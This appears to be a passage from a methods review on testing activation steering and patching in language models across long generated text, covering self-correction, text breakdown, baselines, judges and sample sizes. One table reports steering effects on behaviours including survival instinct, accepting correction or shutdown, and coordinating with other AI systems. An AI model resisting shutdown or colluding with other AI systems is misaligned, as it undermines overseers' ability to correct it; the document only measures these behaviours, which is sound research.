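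In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was steered towards body positions while it explained how to calculate a probability. The model began by describing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The steering was still active, and the new explanation included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Such recoveries were uncommon. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 replies. These figures include only explicit restarts, not replies that drifted back to the topic without comment.

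They then looked for features involved in the corrections and found 26 that responded differently depending on whether a reply matched its question or belonged to another one. Setting these features to zero reduced the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. When random features matched for activity were set to zero instead, the rate was 4.2%, which was statistically compatible with no change.

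If the replies were independent, a drop from 3.8% to 2.8% would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.006). The evidence is weaker than that because the replies came from only 38 prompts. But the effect also appeared on 20 new prompts, where the same intervention produced a relative reduction of 30–45% in a rate of 5.0%.

Setting the 26 features to zero barely changed the quality of the first attempt, which scored 27.4 out of 100 with the ablation and 26.3 without it. A researcher who tested only the opening words could have concluded that these features play no role in the model's response to steering.

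McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether the model needs to detect the steering to correct itself. They took the off-topic openings of steered replies and had an unsteered copy of the model continue them. This copy corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction. A prompt that stops before the first word of the answer contains no off-topic text for the model to correct.

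It is less clear why the steered model stays on topic after the correction. Across 447 corrected replies, the text after the correction scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers instead gave the steered model an on-topic passage of the same length, its continuation scored 30.4, and with no passage it scored 8.7. They conclude that on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. Selection could account for some of the rest, because the 54.5 comes only from replies that had already recovered, while the 30.4 comes from new attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

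### Repeated steering can damage the text

To steer longer text, researchers usually add the vector at every new token. If this produces an odd word, the model reads that word as it generates the rest of the text, which can lead to more errors. A one-token test can't detect this effect because it ends before the model reads any of its own output.

In LeVi and colleagues' results for Gemma, the added vector at the highest strength was as long as the activation itself. At that strength, the model answered "yes" for all 12 unrelated objects on both the desert and ocean questions, and every answer was valid, but its open-ended text broke down in both cases. The setting was therefore useless for writing despite its perfect score on the yes/no test.

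McKenzie and colleagues found that self-correction was most common at moderate steering strengths, and that stronger steering led to repetition. In Subbiah and colleagues' experiments, stronger steering made a trait more obvious but the text less coherent. For each trait, they therefore looked for the strength that expressed it most clearly while keeping the average coherence score at 75 out of 100 or higher.

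Testing how well a model predicts existing text does not fully measure this damage. Raj found that steering raised the models' perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how poorly they predict each next token, by an average of 6.6%. In that test, the model predicts each token from the article's actual preceding text instead of its own output (teacher forcing), so it cannot fall into a loop, as Llama 3.1 may have done in the replies that never ended.

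Damaged text can also distort the score for the intended behaviour. A reply that breaks down into repeated phrases contains no clear refusal, so a judge may give it a lower refusal score even though the model has not become more willing to help. This might be one reason steering in either direction along Raj's refusal vector lowered that score.

### A label can change while the decision does not

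Many one-token tests ask a model to classify a situation. An intervention could change the model's classification without changing how it acts, because classification and behavior may depend on different internal information.

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for such a gap using a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risks after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. They built a direction from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was settled. In Gemma 3 4B, this direction distinguished the two versions in 91% of another 756 pairs.

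They then steered the model along this direction on 648 casino and investment prompts. The model had to choose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and rate its appetite for risk from 1 to 5. The median change was zero for both answers at every steering strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they added the vector, but it also rose by 12 francs when they subtracted the vector.

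In a separate test, the model had to label each situation "realized" or "paper". Adding a similar vector raised the share of "realized" labels from 14.0% to 19.8%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 12.0%. Steering initially appeared to change the label but not the decision.

Walsh and Barkett treat the label test only as a diagnostic check, for good reasons. They used a different vector for it, built from all their prompts, and some of the test prompts contained the instructions twice. The labels were also correct only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

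The two results are also hard to compare because a median can miss an effect as small as the one on the labels. The share of "realized" labels rose by about 6 percentage points. If the vector had changed the wager on 6% of prompts, the median change would still have been zero. The average wager rose in both steering directions, which is better evidence against control over the decision, but the study gives no confidence intervals for these increases. Each comparison also excluded about a quarter of the prompts because they lacked a valid pair of answers.

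The study therefore gives only weak evidence that a label can change while a decision stays the same. But it shows that the problem can occur without long text, since the wager and the risk rating are each a single number.

### The ranking of methods can carry over

Other evidence suggests that one-token tests can be a useful guide to longer text. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared four ways of building a steering vector for seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The average-difference method worked best for all seven on multiple-choice questions. In free text, it ranked first for four and second to a classifier-based method for the other three.

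For the free-text test, Im and Li built new vectors from written answers instead of option letters. Their results therefore support the choice of method but do not show that a vector from a multiple-choice test will work in free text.

The size of an effect carried over much less well. The table shows the results for the average-difference method. The middle column gives the probability of the matching answer on multiple-choice questions, and the last column gives the difference between GPT-4's 1-to-10 ratings of replies written with the vector added and with it subtracted.

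| Behaviour | Probability with vector subtracted → added | Difference in rating of written replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 23% → 88% | 0.40 |
| Accepting correction or shutdown | 24% → 86% | 2.28 |
| Coordinating with other AI systems | 14% → 69% | 0.22 |
| Self-awareness | 14% → 65% | 0.76 |
| Survival instinct | 22% → 62% | 0.89 |
| Wealth seeking | 28% → 64% | 0.44 |
| Taking one box in Newcomb's problem, a decision puzzle | 32% → 65% | 2.66 |

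Steering changed refusal the most on multiple-choice questions, by 64 percentage points, but its effect on refusal in written replies was one of the smallest. The behaviour at the bottom of the table changed the least on multiple-choice questions and the most in written replies. Im and Li tuned the steering strengths for the multiple-choice questions but used a fixed strength for the written replies, which may explain some of this difference. With only seven behaviours, the reversal could also be partly due to chance. Still, the results suggest that multiple-choice tests are better for deciding which steering method to try than for predicting how much it will change what a model writes.

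## Testing behaviour that unfolds over many tokens

To measure how much an intervention changes what a model writes, researchers have to score whole generated texts, called rollouts. They need to decide when to intervene during generation, which runs to compare, how to score each rollout, and how many rollouts to generate.

### Prompt, single step or every step

As a model writes, the software stores values from earlier positions that the attention heads use to compute later tokens. An intervention at one position can therefore affect later text both through the stored values it alters and through the words it causes the model to write. To separate these effects, a researcher can have an untouched copy of the model continue the altered text, as McKenzie and colleagues did in their study of self-correction.

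| When the researcher intervenes | What the test can show | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| On the prompt only | Whether information present before the answer begins affects the whole answer | Missing what the model works out while writing |
| At one step of the answer | Whether a particular moment matters | Combining states from texts that no longer correspond |
| At every step | Whether a lasting push changes the behaviour | Damage that builds up over the text |

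*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compares Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering with the same models answering directly. The models were given instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 300 words or using no commas. In 215 cases, a model followed an instruction in one mode but not the other. Senthil Kumar patched only prompt activations, copying them from the successful mode into the failing one, one component of one layer at a time. The model then wrote a complete new answer, which the program checked.

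Researchers usually patch with a hook, a function that runs every time a chosen component runs, which during generation is once for each new token. Senthil Kumar's hook changes activations only during the pass over the prompt. If it stayed active, it would overwrite the new tokens' activations with ones saved from the prompt. At the fortieth token of the answer, for instance, it might replace an MLP's output with what that MLP computed for the first token of the question. The MLP's output would then not depend on the answer so far, and the result would mostly reflect this damage. Steering at every step is less destructive because it adds a vector to each activation instead of replacing it.

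The patches restored instruction-following more often for instructions about exact form, such as avoiding commas, than for instructions that require counting or planning across the answer. Average rates for the four model sizes were 32% to 58% for exact form and 14% to 40% for counting or planning. Senthil Kumar suggests that the prompt's activations more often contain what the model needs for exact form, while planning depends more on the written reasoning.

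The prompts in the paper's appendix cast doubt on this reading. They are identical in the two modes until the end, where the direct-answer version adds an empty block in place of the reasoning. In these models, an activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position. The patch covered only the positions that the two prompts share, so it should have replaced each activation with the same value, apart from rounding error, and had no effect.

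Tiny rounding differences can still change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then change too. This could explain why the success rates of attention and MLP patches were always within 1.2 percentage points of each other. It could also explain the difference between the two kinds of instruction. For instructions about exact form, the failing runs were the ones with written reasoning, and a long reasoning text gives small differences more chances to grow. Senthil Kumar does not report rerunning each failing prompt in the same code without a patch, which would have shown how many of the failures disappear without one.

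### Why patched runs need an unpatched rerun

An unpatched rerun matters even more when the software samples tokens at random. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly in 30% of runs. If a researcher reruns the incorrect ones with a patch that does nothing, about 30% will come out right because the model has had another try.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) included this baseline in a study of why the same prompt sometimes leads to a correct answer and sometimes to a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote 20 completions for each of 61 prompts. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. After "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", for example, the model wrote "Naypyidaw" in some runs and "Yangon", the former capital, in others.

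The correct and hallucinated runs start from the same prompt, so their activations are identical until the model has sampled its first token. Akarlar therefore patched after that token, copying an activation at one layer from a correct run into a hallucinated one, or the reverse. Each patch had 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts. The controls copied activations from another prompt and from other hallucinated runs.

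| Activation copied into a hallucinated run | Runs that became correct |
|---|---|
| From a correct run on the same prompt | 8 of 24 (33.3%) |
| From a correct run on another prompt | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
| From another hallucinated run on the same prompt | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| None: the model answered the prompt again | 5 of 48 (10.4%) |

The rate in the first row is higher than in the last (p = 0.025), but 33.3% was the best result among 28 layers, which averaged 16.0%. If every layer had a true rate of 16% and the trials were independent, the best of 28 would reach 33% more than half the time. Correction rates also varied widely when Akarlar tested the same patch, at layer 20 after the first token, in three parts of the study (20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5%).

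The reverse patches seemed much more effective. Copying a hallucinated activation into a correct run produced a hallucination in 68.5% of trials on average, and in 87.5% at the best layer. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is easy to induce and hard to reverse.

That conclusion lacks its most important baseline, the rate at which unpatched reruns hallucinate. Akarlar instead compares the corruption rates with the 10.4% of unpatched reruns that were correct. Most of the other unpatched reruns were probably hallucinations, so the patch may simply have returned the model to its usual answer. The per-prompt counts from the first round of sampling support this explanation. Without any patch, 55% of completions across the 27 prompts were hallucinations and 32% were correct.

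Patched runs keep their first token, so a better baseline than rerunning from the prompt would keep that token too and resample the rest, separately for runs that began correctly and runs that began wrongly. A run that has already begun to write "Yangon" has little chance of ending with "Naypyidaw", whatever happens to its activations.

Akarlar also reports that correction needs lasting intervention, because patching four consecutive steps corrected 8 of 24 runs (33.3%), while patching a single step corrected 3 of 24 (12.5%). This difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17). Akarlar calls the layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per patch.

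### A rhyme eight tokens later

The baseline is simpler when the new outcome rarely occurs without the intervention. *Where's the Plan?* patched the first line of a couplet and checked the rhyme at the end of the second, about eight tokens after the line break. If the first line ends in "fright", the second will seldom rhyme with "fear" without the patch.

The study patched either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it produced the other rhyme in 63% of completions (95% interval 48% to 78%). The information about the rhyme had evidently moved to the line break before the model wrote the second line.

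In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word had an effect, but patching the line break had almost none. Linear classifiers could still predict the coming rhyme from the line break in both models. A researcher who relied on the classifiers would have concluded that all three models use the line break the same way.

Replacing the last word's activation with zeros, or with an activation from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the other rhyme. These controls are fairly easy to pass because neither replacement contains a competing rhyme. A stricter test would use a donor line ending in a word with a third sound, such as "snow", and check whether the second line rhymes with that word.

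The paper traces the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads. Copying their outputs at the line break produced the other rhyme in 46% of completions. This rose to 57% in a stricter test, where the copied outputs reflected only the change to the last word. Copying the outputs of random sets of heads had no effect. The results show that the model carries the required sound to the line break, but not that it has already chosen the rhyming word. Anthropic's swap of "fight" for "light" tested whether the model had chosen a word more directly, since it changed one specific word.

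### A random direction that changed the stories

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered a model as it wrote entire stories. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from the activation at the end of one story event, whether the next event would be social, meaning one that changes the relations between characters. They then used the classifier's direction to steer OLMo-3.1-32B as it responded to "Write a long story", at the last token of the prompt and every token after it.

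They compared four conditions: no steering, the direction added, the direction subtracted, and a random direction of equal length added. They tested each at six strengths, with 100 stories per condition and strength, for 2,400 in total. Each story used a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, and all four conditions used the same 100 seeds. Matching seeds removes some of the noise, but the benefit is probably limited, because the same draws select different words once two stories have diverged.

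The table shows the change in the average share of social events at the two highest strengths, in percentage points.

| Condition, compared with no steering | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction added | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Direction subtracted | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random direction added | −6.6 | −7.8 |

Subtracting the direction seems to have a larger effect than adding it when the baseline is unsteered stories. When the baseline is the random direction, adding has the larger effect. At strength 16, it raises the share by 23.7 points, while subtracting lowers the share by 17.8. Disturbing the model may therefore cause part of the drop after subtraction and offset part of the rise after addition.

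It is uncertain how much to adjust for this, because Jung and colleagues used only one random direction. Their p-values below 0.001 therefore show only that the classifier's direction differs from that one.

Adding the direction at strength 16 also made other kinds of events less common. The share of events that change a character's thoughts or feelings fell by 7.0 percentage points, and the share that change the outside world fell by 9.8 points. An event could belong to several categories, so a rise in one did not force the others to fall. The direction evidently alters the story's mix of events more broadly than its name suggests.

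### Three ways to score longer text

| Measure | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of two fixed texts | No randomness, and few enough runs to test every attention head | Anything the model would write instead |
| Branches from a shared opening | A clear starting point for the effect | Results for other openings |
| Free rollouts | The behaviour as it appears in use | Precision, because both writing and scoring add noise |

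Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, used fixed texts to look for attention heads that control a whole reply. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse", followed by the same question. The model answered both, always choosing the most probable token. They then kept the prose prompt, patched one head with its output from the verse prompt, and calculated:

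score = ln P(verse reply | prose prompt, patch) − ln P(prose reply | prose prompt, patch)

Each term is the summed log probability of a whole reply, calculated by teacher forcing. The formula leaves out the unpatched score because it is the same for every head and so doesn't affect their ranking. To measure the effect of one patch, a researcher has to subtract the unpatched score.

That subtraction removes most of the length problem when the answers are short and similar in length. When replies are long, general damage can still favour the shorter one. In the invented example below, the prose reply has 200 tokens, the verse reply has 100, and a harmful patch lowers the log probability of every token by 0.1.

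| | Prose reply | Verse reply | Verse − prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | −100 | −150 | −50 |
| Harmful patch | −120 | −160 | −40 |

The patch has the same effect on every token, but the totals make it seem to move the model 10 points towards verse. Dividing each total by its number of tokens gives a difference of −1.0 in both rows, which correctly shows no shift towards verse. But averaging also makes a large change at one important token count half as much in the longer reply. Cutting both replies to the same length avoids both problems. As with one-token answers, reporting the two totals separately also helps to reveal damage.

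Like any score based on teacher forcing, this one cannot detect repetition or self-correction. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested their ranking on free text by using it to choose heads for steering and having another model judge the replies. When they steered Qwen-14B towards refusal by adding average differences, the success rate averaged 46% with the chosen heads and 25% with random ones across many settings. When the goal was to make replies to users' poems less flattering, the rates were 78% and 64%.

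The random heads still received steering vectors built from the same prompt pairs, so this control tests the choice of heads, not the content of the vectors. The 64% result suggests that the choice of heads matters less for reducing flattery. The fixed-text ranking also did not always perform best. When the researchers steered Qwen-14B towards verse by overwriting the heads with average values, the heads it chose reached only 20%, while heads chosen by a linear classifier reached 45%.

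To find out when a behaviour becomes settled, a researcher can keep the first part of a reply, generate many continuations (branches) from it with and without the intervention, and compare how often each group shows the behaviour. If 30 of 100 continuations are correct without the intervention and 55 of 100 are correct with it, the effect is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points. Because both groups start from the same words, a difference in the opening cannot explain the result.

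Akarlar also found that correct and hallucinated runs had the same predictions before the first token and clearly different ones just after it, and takes this as a sign that the model commits early. But the runs were sorted by their final answers, and a run that ends in "Naypyidaw" usually starts with a different token from one that ends in "Yangon". The predictions would therefore differ after the first token whether or not the model commits early. Sampling many branches from each first token would show how much that token determines the final answer.

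The main drawback of branches is that the opening of a reply can already rule out the behaviour. A reply that begins "Great plan!" may never raise an objection, so an intervention that starts after that opening could fail even if it would have worked from the prompt. Testing several cut points in each reply guards against this.

### Rules, judges and broken text

Free rollouts need a scoring method that works on whatever the model writes. A rule is best when the behaviour is clearly defined. *Where's the Plan?* looked up rhymes in a pronunciation dictionary, which is consistent but misses rhymes that the dictionary doesn't cover. Akarlar searched each completion for expected right and wrong answers. For a prompt about the 23rd president of the United States, this left 17 of 20 completions in neither category. A patch could change how many completions are left unclassified, so a paper should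 report that number as well.

When no rule can measure the behaviour, researchers use another model as a judge. Jung and colleagues had a model mark the main events in each story and label their types, without telling it which condition the story came from. To check the judge, three people read 408 passages from 30 stories without knowing which passages it had marked. A majority agreed with 91.9% of the judge's main events, but also counted as main events 28.6% of the minor-action passages it had left out. For the social label, the judge's agreement with the majority was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

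The check covered only unsteered stories. Steering may change how explicitly a story describes its events, so the judge could detect more events even if the plot stayed the same. The sample that humans check should therefore include stories from every condition.

Narrow questions also make a judge easier to check. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues asked whether one reply pointed out more flaws than another, which did not require the judge to check whether the flaws were real. A question about one particular flaw would be harder to satisfy by accident.

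Broken text can look like a successful result. Jung and colleagues scored any story without events as zero so that they could keep every story in the analysis. In a pilot with Gemma-4-31B, every steered story broke down at strength 16. The share of social events fell by 23.67 points whether they added or subtracted the direction, because every steered story scored zero. A researcher who had only subtracted the direction might have reported that subtracting it suppresses social events.

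Excluding the broken stories would create a different problem, because the remaining ones might come from seeds on which steering had little effect. It is better to keep them in the main analysis, report how many there were in each condition, and check whether the result depends on how they are scored. The result held under this check in OLMo, where adding the direction at strength 32 left 7 of 100 stories without events but raised the average number of social events per story from 3.67 to 4.83.

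### How many prompts and how many rollouts

With m prompts and n rollouts per prompt in each condition, the standard error of the average effect is roughly:

standard error ≈ √[(s² + 2p(1 − p)/n) / m]

Here p is the rate of the behaviour, and s is the standard deviation of the true effect across prompts. The table assumes p is 40% and s is 15 percentage points, and shows different ways to divide 400 rollouts per condition.

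| Prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 5.9 points |
| 40 | 10 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.8 points |
| 400 | 1 | 3.5 points |

Increasing the number of prompts from 10 to 40 helps a good deal, but increasing it from 100 to 400 adds little. A single rollout per prompt also cannot show whether the behaviour was already certain or impossible on that prompt. If good prompts are hard to write, 40 prompts with ten rollouts each is a reasonable compromise.

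Judging from Jung and colleagues' intervals, the difference between two matched stories had a standard deviation of about 24 points. With that much noise, an experiment would need about 180 seeds per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. All the stories would still come from one prompt, so the result might not hold for stories on other subjects.

### A protocol for one invented behaviour

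Suppose a researcher has a steering vector meant to make a model point out problems in a user's travel plans. The behaviour has no fixed wording and can appear anywhere in the reply.

1. Write 60 plans in two versions. In the flawed version of one plan, the connecting flight leaves 20 minutes before the first flight lands. The corrected version changes only the departure time. Use other kinds of flaw in other plans, such as a museum visit on a day when the museum is closed.
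2. Generate ten untouched replies to each flawed plan. Drop the plans on which the model always or never mentions the flaw, and report how many there were. Suppose 40 remain. Generate new untouched replies for the main test, because chance helped to decide which plans passed.
3. Choose the layer and strength on a separate set of plans, with a limit on the share of broken replies. The probability of two fixed replies, one with an objection and one without, can narrow down the layers cheaply.
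4. Generate ten replies to both versions of each plan in 22 conditions: no intervention, the vector at every step, the vector on the prompt only, and 19 random vectors of equal length at every step. This takes 17,600 replies.
5. Shuffle the replies and ask a judge whether each one says that this particular part of the plan will not work. Ask separately whether the reply is coherent and complete. Have two people check a sample from every condition.
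6. Subtract the change on the corrected plans from the change on the flawed ones. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole plans.

The results might look like this:

| Condition | Objects to flawed plan | Objects to corrected plan | Broken replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40% | 4% | 1% |
| Vector at every step | 65% | 7% | 3% |
| Vector on prompt only | 52% | 5% | 1% |
| Random vectors, average | 38% | 5% | 3% |

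The specific effect of steering at every step is (65 − 40) − (7 − 4) = 22 points. If none of the 19 random vectors has a specific effect that large, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest possible with 19 vectors. Steering only the prompt has a specific effect of 11 points, so changing how the model reads the plan produces about half of the full effect.

The researcher can then use branches to test whether the vector also works later in a reply. They take unsteered replies that raise no objection to a flawed plan in their first two sentences, and continue each one from that point with and without the vector. If 10% of the unsteered continuations and 30% of the steered ones mention the flaw, the vector can still change a reply that began by accepting the plan.
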